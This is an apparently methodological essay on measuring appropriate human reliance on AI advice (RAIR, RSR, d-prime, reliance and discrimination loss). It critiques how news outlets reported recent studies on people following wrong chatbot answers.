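Those numbers can be very small. In Cohen and colleagues' puzzle experiment, the AI was wrong on four of the ten puzzles, and unaided students solved about a quarter. If similar students had answered before seeing the AI's advice, and had done equally well on the puzzles it got right and the ones it got wrong, each would have had, on average, about one right answer that the AI contradicted. A student's RSR would therefore usually have been 0 or 100%, and many students would have had no score. Researchers should pool the cases across students or use a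 statistical model that allows for the small numbers, because averaging individual scores leaves out everyone without one.

### When people just follow more

An explanation or warning can change how often people follow advice without making them any better at judging it. Suppose an explanation makes people 10 percentage points more likely to follow advice, whether it is right or wrong. A researcher counts a case as appropriate if the person followed right advice or rejected wrong advice. If the assistant is right 70% of the time, the share of appropriate cases rises by 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10, or 4 percentage points, but if it is right only 30% of the time, the share falls by 4 points.

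*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points with one form of advice and 3.8 points with another. When the advice was wrong, people corrected it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The effect of explanations on how often people followed advice did not detectably depend on whether the advice was right, and the paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

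Reporting RAIR and RSR together makes this pattern easier to see. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) tested explanations that showed people similar examples and explanations that listed the features that had influenced the AI. RAIR was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone (99% interval). RSR was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than without any explanation (95% interval). The intervals are wide and the comparison groups differ, but examples seem to have made people accept more of both the correct and the incorrect advice.

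Ma and colleagues had a more encouraging result when they helped people judge how confident to be in their own predictions. Under-reliance fell and accuracy improved, but over-reliance did not fall, so a study that measured only over-reliance would have missed the benefit.

### How well people tell right advice from wrong

The simplest measure of discrimination is the rate at which people follow right advice minus the rate at which they follow wrong advice. Shaw and Nave report both rates for people who opened the chat. The last two columns are calculated from their figures.

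| Group | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice | Gap | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 92.7% | 79.8% | 12.9 points | 0.6 |
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% | 5.7 points | 0.2 |
| Study 2, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% | −4.9 points | −0.1 |
| Study 3, no incentives | 87.6% | 80.0% | 7.6 points | 0.3 |
| Study 3, incentives and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% | 34.5 points | 1.2 |

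The percentage-point gap between how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice can be misleading near the ends of the scale. Someone who follows 99% of right advice and 86% of wrong advice has the same 13-point gap as someone who follows 56.5% and 43.5%. But the first person almost never rejects right advice, while the second often rejects right advice and often follows wrong advice.

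The index d′ ("d-prime") corrects for this. It comes from signal detection theory, which psychologists use to separate how well people can distinguish two things from how willing they are to say yes:

d′ = z(follow rate for right advice) − z(follow rate for wrong advice)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 98% becomes about 2. A d′ of 0 means someone follows right and wrong advice equally often. In the example, d′ is about 1.2 for the first person and 0.3 for the second.

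For Study 1, d′ is 1.45 − 0.83, or about 0.6. For the motivated group in Study 3, it is 1.42 − 0.19, or about 1.2. If the theory's assumptions hold, people shown one right and one wrong piece of advice would pick the right one about 67% of the time with a d′ of 0.6 and about 81% of the time with a d′ of 1.2, compared with 50% by guessing.

Shaw and Nave interpret the motivated group's follow rates as a sign that these participants were better at telling right advice from wrong. The fair comparison is with the other group in Study 3, which had a d′ of 0.3, so the rise is about 0.9. But participants with the chatbot never gave a first answer, and some of them would have reached the same answer as the chatbot anyway. The chatbot's wrong answers were the ones people already found tempting, so someone who fell for a puzzle's trick was counted as following the wrong advice even if they ignored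 it. This may also explain why people with 30 seconds per puzzle followed wrong advice slightly more often than right advice.

We can check how much this matters by imagining people who open the chat but ignore it, make only the tempting errors, and are as accurate as each group in Study 3 was alone. Without incentives, they would match right advice 42% of the time and wrong advice 58% of the time, for a d′ of −0.4. With incentives and feedback, they would match right advice 64% of the time and wrong advice 36% of the time, for a d′ of 0.7. The index would rise by about 1.1 although nobody had used the advice. The actual rise in Study 3 was 0.9.

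The motivated group was better at the puzzles, which could account for all of its higher d′. Real participants did use the chatbot, and solving the puzzle is a good way to check its answer, but the higher d′ doesn't show that the group had become better at judging advice in particular.

A two-stage design would reduce this problem because researchers could calculate d′ from only the cases where the person and the AI disagreed and one of them was right. The follow rate is then RAIR for right advice and 1 − RSR for wrong advice. The moderator who picks at random has rates of 75% and 75%, which correctly gives a d′ of 0. If researchers used all 100 reviews, the rates would be 91% and 88%, and d′ would be about 0.2.

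The bell-curve conversion also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 100%, which often happens if a participant sees only three or four wrong answers. Researchers can add 0.5 to each count or estimate d′ for the whole group with a statistical model.

### How much of the followed advice is wrong

Follow rates can also answer a question that matters to anyone who uses the results of AI-assisted work: how much of the advice that people accepted was wrong? Let F1 be the follow rate for right advice and F0 the follow rate for wrong advice. Then:

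share of followed advice that is wrong = (1 − r)·F0 / [r·F1 + (1 − r)·F0]

The table keeps the follow rates from Shaw and Nave's first study and changes only the assistant's reliability.

| Assistant reliability (r) | Share of all advice that people follow | Share of all advice that is wrong | Share of followed advice that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 90% | 89% |
| 50% | 86% | 50% | 46% |
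| 80% | 90% | 20% | 18% |
| 95% | 92% | 5% | 4% |

At the 50% reliability that Shaw and Nave chose, nearly half of the answers people accepted from the chatbot were wrong. At 95% reliability, the same follow rates would make about 4% of accepted answers wrong. The values in the last two columns are close at every reliability level because people with these follow rates reject very few of the wrong answers. With the motivated group's follow rates, the share of accepted answers that are wrong would fall to 38% at 50% reliability and to 3% at 95%.

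F0 might rise if people learned that the assistant was dependable. But even if they followed every wrong answer from the assistant that was right 95% of the time, only about 5% of the advice they followed would be wrong.

When a question has more than two possible answers, people can reject wrong advice and still answer incorrectly, but an override rate counts this as a success. Across their three studies, Shaw and Nave found that people who had opened the chat and received wrong advice followed it 73.2% of the time, rejected it and answered correctly 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but were still wrong 7.1% of the time. Under time pressure, successful corrections fell to 6.2% and failed ones rose to 13.8%.

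### Separating how often from when

All the measures so far depend on whether the advice turned out to be right. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) notes that appropriate reliance is not well defined and distinguishes this "outcome-graded" approach from a "strategy-graded" one. The second depends on whether following the advice was the best choice given what the person could know, as in the rule for rational deference.

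Guo and colleagues turn the strategy-graded approach into a calculation. They compare people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the same cases, the same first answers and the same advice. The calculation uses three scores:

- The *rational benchmark* is the best score that the ideal decision-maker can expect.
- The *mis-reliant benchmark* is the best score the ideal decision-maker can expect if they have to follow the AI in the same share of disagreements as the person did.
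- The actual score is what the person achieved.

The difference between the two benchmarks is the *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. The difference between the mis-reliant benchmark and the actual score is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

The moderator follows the AI in 30 of 40 disagreements and scores 75. The type of loss depends on whether the reviews contain clues about who is right. Suppose they contain none. The AI is right in 30 of the 40 disagreements, so the best policy is to follow it every time and score 80. Anyone who follows it in only 30 can do no better than choose those 30 at random, which gives a score of 75 on average. So the moderator's whole loss of 5 reviews is reliance loss.

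At the other extreme, a careful reader could work out from each review who is right. The best policy is then to follow the AI in the 30 disagreements where it is right and reject it in the other 10, for a score of 90. That policy follows the AI as often as the moderator did, so there is no reliance loss, and the moderator's 15-point loss is all discrimination loss.

Most real evidence is somewhere in between. Suppose that 10 of the 40 disputed reviews are sarcastic, and that the AI is right on three of those and on 27 of the other 30. The best policy is to reject its advice on the sarcastic reviews and accept it on the rest, which scores 84.

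| What the reviews reveal | Rational benchmark | Mis-reliant benchmark | Actual score | Reliance loss | Discrimination loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 75 | 75 | 5 | 0 |
| Whether the review is sarcastic | 84 | 84 | 75 | 0 | 9 |
| Who is right | 90 | 90 | 75 | 0 | 15 |

The moderator's behaviour, RAIR and RSR are identical in all three rows, but the remedy differs. When the reviews reveal nothing, the remedy is to tell the moderator to follow the AI every time, even though they already accept wrong advice on 7.5 of the 10 reviews they would have got right. In the other two rows, the moderator follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, but needs help choosing when. Training them to recognise sarcasm would help in the second case, while telling them to trust the AI more would not.

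A person can lose points in both ways at once. A second moderator follows the AI on a random 20 of the 40 disagreements and scores 70. If sarcasm is the only clue, the best score for someone who follows the AI 20 times is 76. This moderator loses 8 points by following the AI too rarely and 6 by choosing the wrong cases.

Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the amount by which the rational benchmark exceeds the better of the AI alone and the person alone. This puts studies with different tasks on one scale, but the results can be hard to interpret. The first moderator's 9-point loss becomes 9 / 4, or 2.25, and the 15-point loss becomes 15 / 10, or 1.5, so the smaller loss looks bigger. When the reviews contain no useful information, the divisor is zero and the ratio is undefined, so it helps to report the losses in points too.

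Guo and colleagues used this method to reanalyse a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered questions from a law-school admission test with an AI that was about as accurate as they were. With its help, they outperformed both the AI and unaided people, but adding explanations didn't improve their scores. The explanations raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. Guo and colleagues found that people did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision-maker would have, but that this reduced their performance very little. Most of the reduction came from following it on the wrong questions, so making people generally more sceptical would have helped little.

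In another experiment, by Lai and Tan, participants judged hotel reviews with an AI that was much better at the task than they were. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained only slightly from having the participants' answers as well as the AI's. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and AI complement each other, because participants had almost no chance of improving on the AI.

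The method's weak point is that researchers have to estimate what the evidence reveals. Every review or test question has a different text, so the data can't show how often the AI is right on "cases like this one" until someone decides which cases are alike. Guo and colleagues calculate an upper limit by assuming that the ideal decision-maker learns the right answer from each text. This assumption, which corresponds to the last row of the table, can misclassify a reliance loss as a discrimination loss. They also calculate a lower limit by grouping similar cases, and report that their conclusions hold with either method. Other researchers should report both limits, because a finding that people discriminate badly means little if no one could have done better with the same information.

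The framework also assumes that people choose between their own answer and the AI's. It doesn't cover a person who settles on a number between the two, or one who uses the AI's reasoning to find a third answer. Guo and colleagues add that discrimination loss can have two causes, since people may misjudge the AI's chance of being right or their own.

### What each measure requires

The next table lists the data each measure needs and what can change its value even if people treat right and wrong advice the same way.

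| Measure | Data needed | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | Advice and final answers | Assistant reliability, and how often people would agree with the assistant anyway |
| Switch fraction | First answers, advice and final answers | Assistant reliability, because the measure mixes right and wrong advice |
| Weight on advice | Numerical first estimates, advice and final estimates | How accurate the advice is and how far it is from people's first estimates |
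| Follow rates for right and wrong advice, and their d′ | Advice, final answers, the answer key and a record of who consulted the assistant | How good people are at the questions |
| RAIR and RSR | First answers, advice, final answers and the answer key | Which questions people get wrong alone |
| Reliance loss and discrimination loss | All the data for RAIR and RSR, the value of each outcome and the information people saw | Assistant reliability, the questions, and assumptions about what the evidence reveals |

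Ma and colleagues describe another approach, in which some researchers call reliance appropriate if people follow the AI more when it reports high confidence. This approach needs no answer key, but an AI can be confident and wrong. Studies that use this measure have often found that reliance became more "appropriate" while accuracy stayed the same.

Splitting results by whether the advice was right removes the direct effect of the assistant's reliability, as long as the assistant gives right and wrong advice on equally hard questions and people don't learn how often it errs. Question difficulty can still affect the results. Raees and Papangelis note that people without expertise tend to rely on AI more as tasks become more complex, so a study with harder questions may find a higher RAIR and a lower RSR even with the same participants and assistant. Researchers comparing two assistants on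 these measures should use the same questions for both. Those comparing two groups of people should check that the groups do equally well without the assistant.

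## Reporting the result and checking a headline

An eleven-row table can hold what a reader needs to judge a reliance study. Without those facts, even a careful reader can mistake an effect of the experimenters' choice of questions for a finding about people.

### A minimal results table

The table below is filled in for Shaw and Nave's first study, in which 121 people answered seven puzzles alone and 238 answered them with access to a chatbot. "Missing" means the main text doesn't give the information, although the appendix or the online materials may. The ranges are 95% intervals.

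| What to report | Shaw and Nave's Study 1 |
|---|---|
| Assistant reliability (r), with its interval | "Approximately half"; exact share and interval missing |
| Unassisted accuracy (H) | 45.8% (42.5% to 49.2%) |
| Assisted accuracy (A) | Missing; about 51% by calculation |
| Accuracy when the assistant is right (A1) | 71.0% (67.9% to 74.1%) |
| Accuracy when the assistant is wrong (A0) | 31.5% (28.3% to 34.6%) |
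| AI-alone accuracy | Missing for GPT-4o without the hidden instructions |
| Consultation rate | 54.4% of puzzles with a right answer on offer, 52.8% with a wrong one |
| How the errors arose | Hidden instructions to give the tempting wrong answer, at random for each puzzle |
| What participants knew about the assistant's reliability | Missing |
| Model version | GPT-4o; exact version missing |
| Date of data collection | Missing; the preprint is dated January 2026 |

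The missing figure for r matters little here. If the chatbot had an independent 50% chance of being right on each of the 1,666 puzzles, its reliability was very probably between 47.6% and 52.4%. People also opened the chat about equally often for right and wrong answers, so about 51% of the answers they received were right, provided the chatbot followed its instructions. The interval matters much more when a model makes its own errors.

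Readers can sometimes work out r from the other rows by rearranging the accuracy formula:

r = (A − A0) / (A1 − A0)

In Shaw and Nave's third study, the group without incentives scored 49.6% overall, 68.5% when the chatbot was right and 30.7% when it was wrong. These scores imply that the chatbot was right on (49.6 − 30.7) / (68.5 − 30.7), or 50%, of the questions. The same calculation can also check a paper that reports this rate, since a large mismatch would suggest that the figures come from different sets of questions.

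The missing AI-alone accuracy matters more. People in Study 1 would have done as well with a chatbot as without one if it had been right about 36% of the time, but Shaw and Nave don't report how many of the puzzles GPT-4o solves when it hasn't been told to give wrong answers. Readers therefore can't tell whether the ordinary chatbot would have helped these people. Shaw and Nave could easily have settled this by giving GPT-4o the seven puzzles a few dozen times.

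Studies should report the model's version and the date because these can affect how often the assistant is right. Marcoccia and colleagues write that they chose the model for their film study because it was easy to build into their survey, and that they have no reason to think the specific model influenced how participants behaved. That may be true of how readily people accept an answer, but it can't be true of their accuracy, since some newer models answered most of the film questions correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues also never state r as a number, but they print all 18 stored replies beside the answer key, so readers can count the right ones.

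### What reporting guidelines require

Medical researchers already have checklists for reporting studies of AI. *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence* (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020) presents CONSORT-AI, which adds 14 items to the standard 25-item checklist for randomised trials. Researchers who follow it have to state which version of the algorithm they used, and should also describe how people interacted with the AI and analyse error cases.

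Investigators can analyse errors without reporting r. Liu and colleagues let investigators decide what counts as a performance error, from a small drop in accuracy to a failure to produce any output, so they could analyse a few striking failures and never count the ordinary wrong answers. Liu and colleagues' summary of what a trial report should contain does not include the AI's accuracy on the trial's own cases.

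DECIDE-AI, published in 2022, covers small, early studies of AI systems that support clinical decisions in live use. It comes closer to the table above. Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reproduce its 27 items, several of which concern reliance. Researchers have to report:

- the system's version and its performance in earlier studies
- how many times people used it
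- how far users agreed with it, and any cases in which they departed from its recommendation or changed their minds because of it
- the rate and apparent causes of significant errors.

None of the 27 items requires researchers to report how often the AI was right on the study's own cases, or to report that figure beside the users' accuracy. The AI's performance in earlier studies can't replace this figure, because a model may do much worse on a new study's cases, as Cohen and colleagues' model did on the puzzles they selected. The most similar figure required is the rate of significant errors, but it leaves out any error that the researchers consider minor. Researchers could follow every item and report that doctors agreed with the AI 90% of the time, and readers still wouldn't know whether agreeing was a good idea. One more item would fix this by requiring researchers to report the AI's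 accuracy on the study's cases, and the users' accuracy separately for the cases the AI got right and those it got wrong.

A checklist also helps only if researchers use it. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 studies of AI for detecting glaucoma, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The studies reported 84.7% of the generic items, such as funding and statistical methods, but only 30.3% of the items specific to AI. None cited the DECIDE-AI guideline, partly because nine of the 19 appeared before it. But the gap between the two percentages suggests that researchers tend to leave out details about the AI when their field hasn't yet made a habit of reporting them.

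Both guidelines are for medicine, so they would apply to a trial of doctors using GPT-4 but not to an experiment with film trivia. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy*, a review of AI in cancer treatment, recommends recording from the start how clinicians review, override or act on a model's advice, rather than waiting until the model has proved accurate. Psychologists and computer scientists could do the same without a formal guideline.

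### "Three times less accurate"

The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, published in July 2026, covers the film study. The article discloses that the researchers deliberately chose questions AI models typically fail, and a model that usually got them wrong. But this comes in the second paragraph of the main text, after the headline, the subheading, a summary and a first paragraph full of percentages. Of these earlier parts, the summary comes closest to disclosing it. It says that people trusted wrong AI answers, which readers could easily take to mean that people also trust an ordinary assistant's occasional mistakes.

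Without the disclosure, the headline seems to describe the effect of AI advice in general. The assistant in the study was correct about 6% of the time, so anyone who relied on it heavily was bound to become less accurate. Even the disclosure is too broad, because the newer models Marcoccia and colleagues tested did not typically fail on these questions.

The three main results in the article also come from different experiments.

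| Result in the article | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Willingness to say "I don't know" fell from 44% to 3% | Study 1b |
| Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% | Unpaid participants in Studies 2, 3 and 4 combined |
| Confidence rose from 30% to 76% | Unpaid participants in Study 2 |

Study 2 is the only experiment that measured all three. Among its unpaid participants, "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%, so the people whose confidence rose so sharply were initially much less willing to admit ignorance than the article implies. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking for a confidence rating encouraged people to guess. If so, measuring confidence changes how often people decline to answer, and the 44% and the 30% could not have come from the same group.

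The Next Web again mixes experiments when it reports that payment raised "I don't know" answers from 3% to 8% among people with the AI. The 3% is from Study 1b, which had no payment condition. The 8% matches the paid figure in Study 3, where the unpaid figure was 1.7%. In Study 2, payment made no detectable difference.

"Twice as confident" has a simpler problem, which is that the headline combines the fall in accuracy among unpaid participants with a rise in confidence closer to that of paid participants. Among unpaid participants in Study 2, average confidence was 2.6 times as high with the AI as without it, and accuracy fell to a little over a third of its level without the AI. Among paid participants, confidence roughly doubled and accuracy roughly halved. The paper's abstract does much the same as the headline, describing people as correct about a third as often while their confidence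 "nearly doubled".

An accurate headline would be "People with access to an AI that was nearly always wrong about film details got 9% of the questions right, compared with 28% for people without it." It leaves out confidence, which needs a separate sentence because only one of the experiments measured it.

IBM Think, IBM's news site, covered the same study more carefully. When it first describes the results, it attributes them to "incorrect AI advice". It then explains that the researchers chose the questions because the model got them wrong almost every time, and that the experiments didn't measure how often AI is right in ordinary use. It also reports the "I don't know" figures separately for the first experiment and the replication.

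IBM Think makes one small mistake. It presents 27.5% and 9.2% as accuracy across the experimental conditions, but those figures exclude everyone who had money at stake. A simple average over all the conditions in Studies 2 to 4 gives about 28% without the AI and 13% with it, so accuracy fell by a little more than half rather than two thirds.

### How often people followed ChatGPT's wrong answers

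In March 2026, the technology news site Futurism reported that most people do what ChatGPT says even when it is wrong. The claim rests on Shaw and Nave's first study, in which participants followed 79.8% of wrong answers on the puzzles where they opened the chat. But they opened it on only 52.8% of the puzzles where it would give a wrong answer, so they followed a wrong answer on about 42% of those puzzles (0.528 × 0.798).

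Out of every 100 puzzles where a wrong answer was available from the chatbot, people left the chat closed on about 47, opened it and rejected the answer on about 11, and opened it and followed the answer on about 42. They got about 14 fewer of the 100 right than people working alone. This drop is much smaller than 42 because people would have gotten many of the 42 wrong anyway, often by giving the same tempting answer.

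A headline can fairly use the 80% if it makes clear that these people had chosen to ask. Futurism quotes the phrase "chat-engaged trials" from the paper but doesn't explain it. The Next Web also repeats the 80%, without any condition, in its article on the film study.

Futurism also reports that over 50% of participants chose to use the chatbot, but Shaw and Nave's figure is a percentage of trials, each of which is one person's attempt at one puzzle. Chat use on half of all trials could mean that half the people always used it or that everyone used it half the time. In the second study, people opened the chat on 52% of the trials when it was available, but 315 of the 485 participants (65%) opened it at least twice. Futurism's statement is therefore true but understates how many people used the chatbot.

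The article's most serious omission is that Shaw and Nave used hidden instructions to make the chatbot give wrong answers. The article opens with a BBC finding that chatbots gave wrong answers 45% of the time, then describes people accepting ChatGPT's incorrect answers. Readers would naturally assume that these were ChatGPT's own mistakes. The article also leaves out how much people improved when the chatbot was right.

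One sentence could correct most of this: "When people chose to ask ChatGPT about a logic puzzle, they gave its answer 80% of the time even if researchers had secretly told it to answer incorrectly."

*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds* (Dolan, 2026), a story on the psychology news site PsyPost, shows that a news story can include these details and still be easy to read. Dolan explains that the researchers secretly manipulated the chatbot. He gives people's accuracy when they worked alone, when the chatbot was right and when it was wrong, and quotes Shaw describing the follow rates as "conditional on chat use". But he reports only that the chatbot was right on some puzzles and wrong on others, not that it was right about half the time, so readers can't work out that it helped people overall.

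### Questions for a reader who has only the abstract

Shaw and Nave's abstract gives neither r nor H, but it reports that accuracy rose by 25 points when the chatbot was right and fell by 15 when it was wrong. Those two figures give a break-even reliability of 15 / 40, or about 38%, close to the 36% from the full results. A reader of the abstract alone can therefore work out how often the assistant had to be right to avoid lowering overall accuracy, but not whether it was right that often in the experiment.

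The questions below start with those whose answers can reverse a study's apparent conclusion. If the abstract doesn't answer a question, the full text may, and readers should not draw the conclusion described until they have checked the paper.

1. **How often was the assistant right on the study's questions?** Without this, don't conclude that AI makes people more or less accurate in general.

2. **How accurate were people without the assistant, on the same questions?** If the abstract compares only people who received right and wrong advice, it can't show that anyone was better or worse off for having the assistant.

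3. **Where did the errors come from?** Unless the assistant made them itself on a sample of real questions, don't treat the overall gain or loss as an estimate of what happens in everyday use.

4. **What is each percentage a percentage of?** "80% followed wrong advice" could refer to people, to all questions, or to the questions on which people asked for help. Hold back any sentence that begins "most people" until this is clear.

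5. **How accurate were people when the assistant was right, and when it was wrong?** A single overall score can't be used to predict results with a better or worse model, and it can't show whether people accepted too much advice or too little.

6. **How did the AI do alone on the same questions?** If this is missing, don't conclude that people and AI work well together, or that people would have done better to copy every answer.

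7. **What did participants know about the assistant's reliability?** Don't call people lazy, gullible or irrational for following a wrong answer without knowing what they had seen or been told.

8. **Do the figures come from the same experiment?** If an abstract covers several, don't assume that the people who became less accurate are the ones who became more confident.

9. **Which model did the researchers use, and when?** Without a version and a date, the result applies to an unknown assistant. It may still be good evidence about how people treat advice, but not about how much today's assistants help or harm them.
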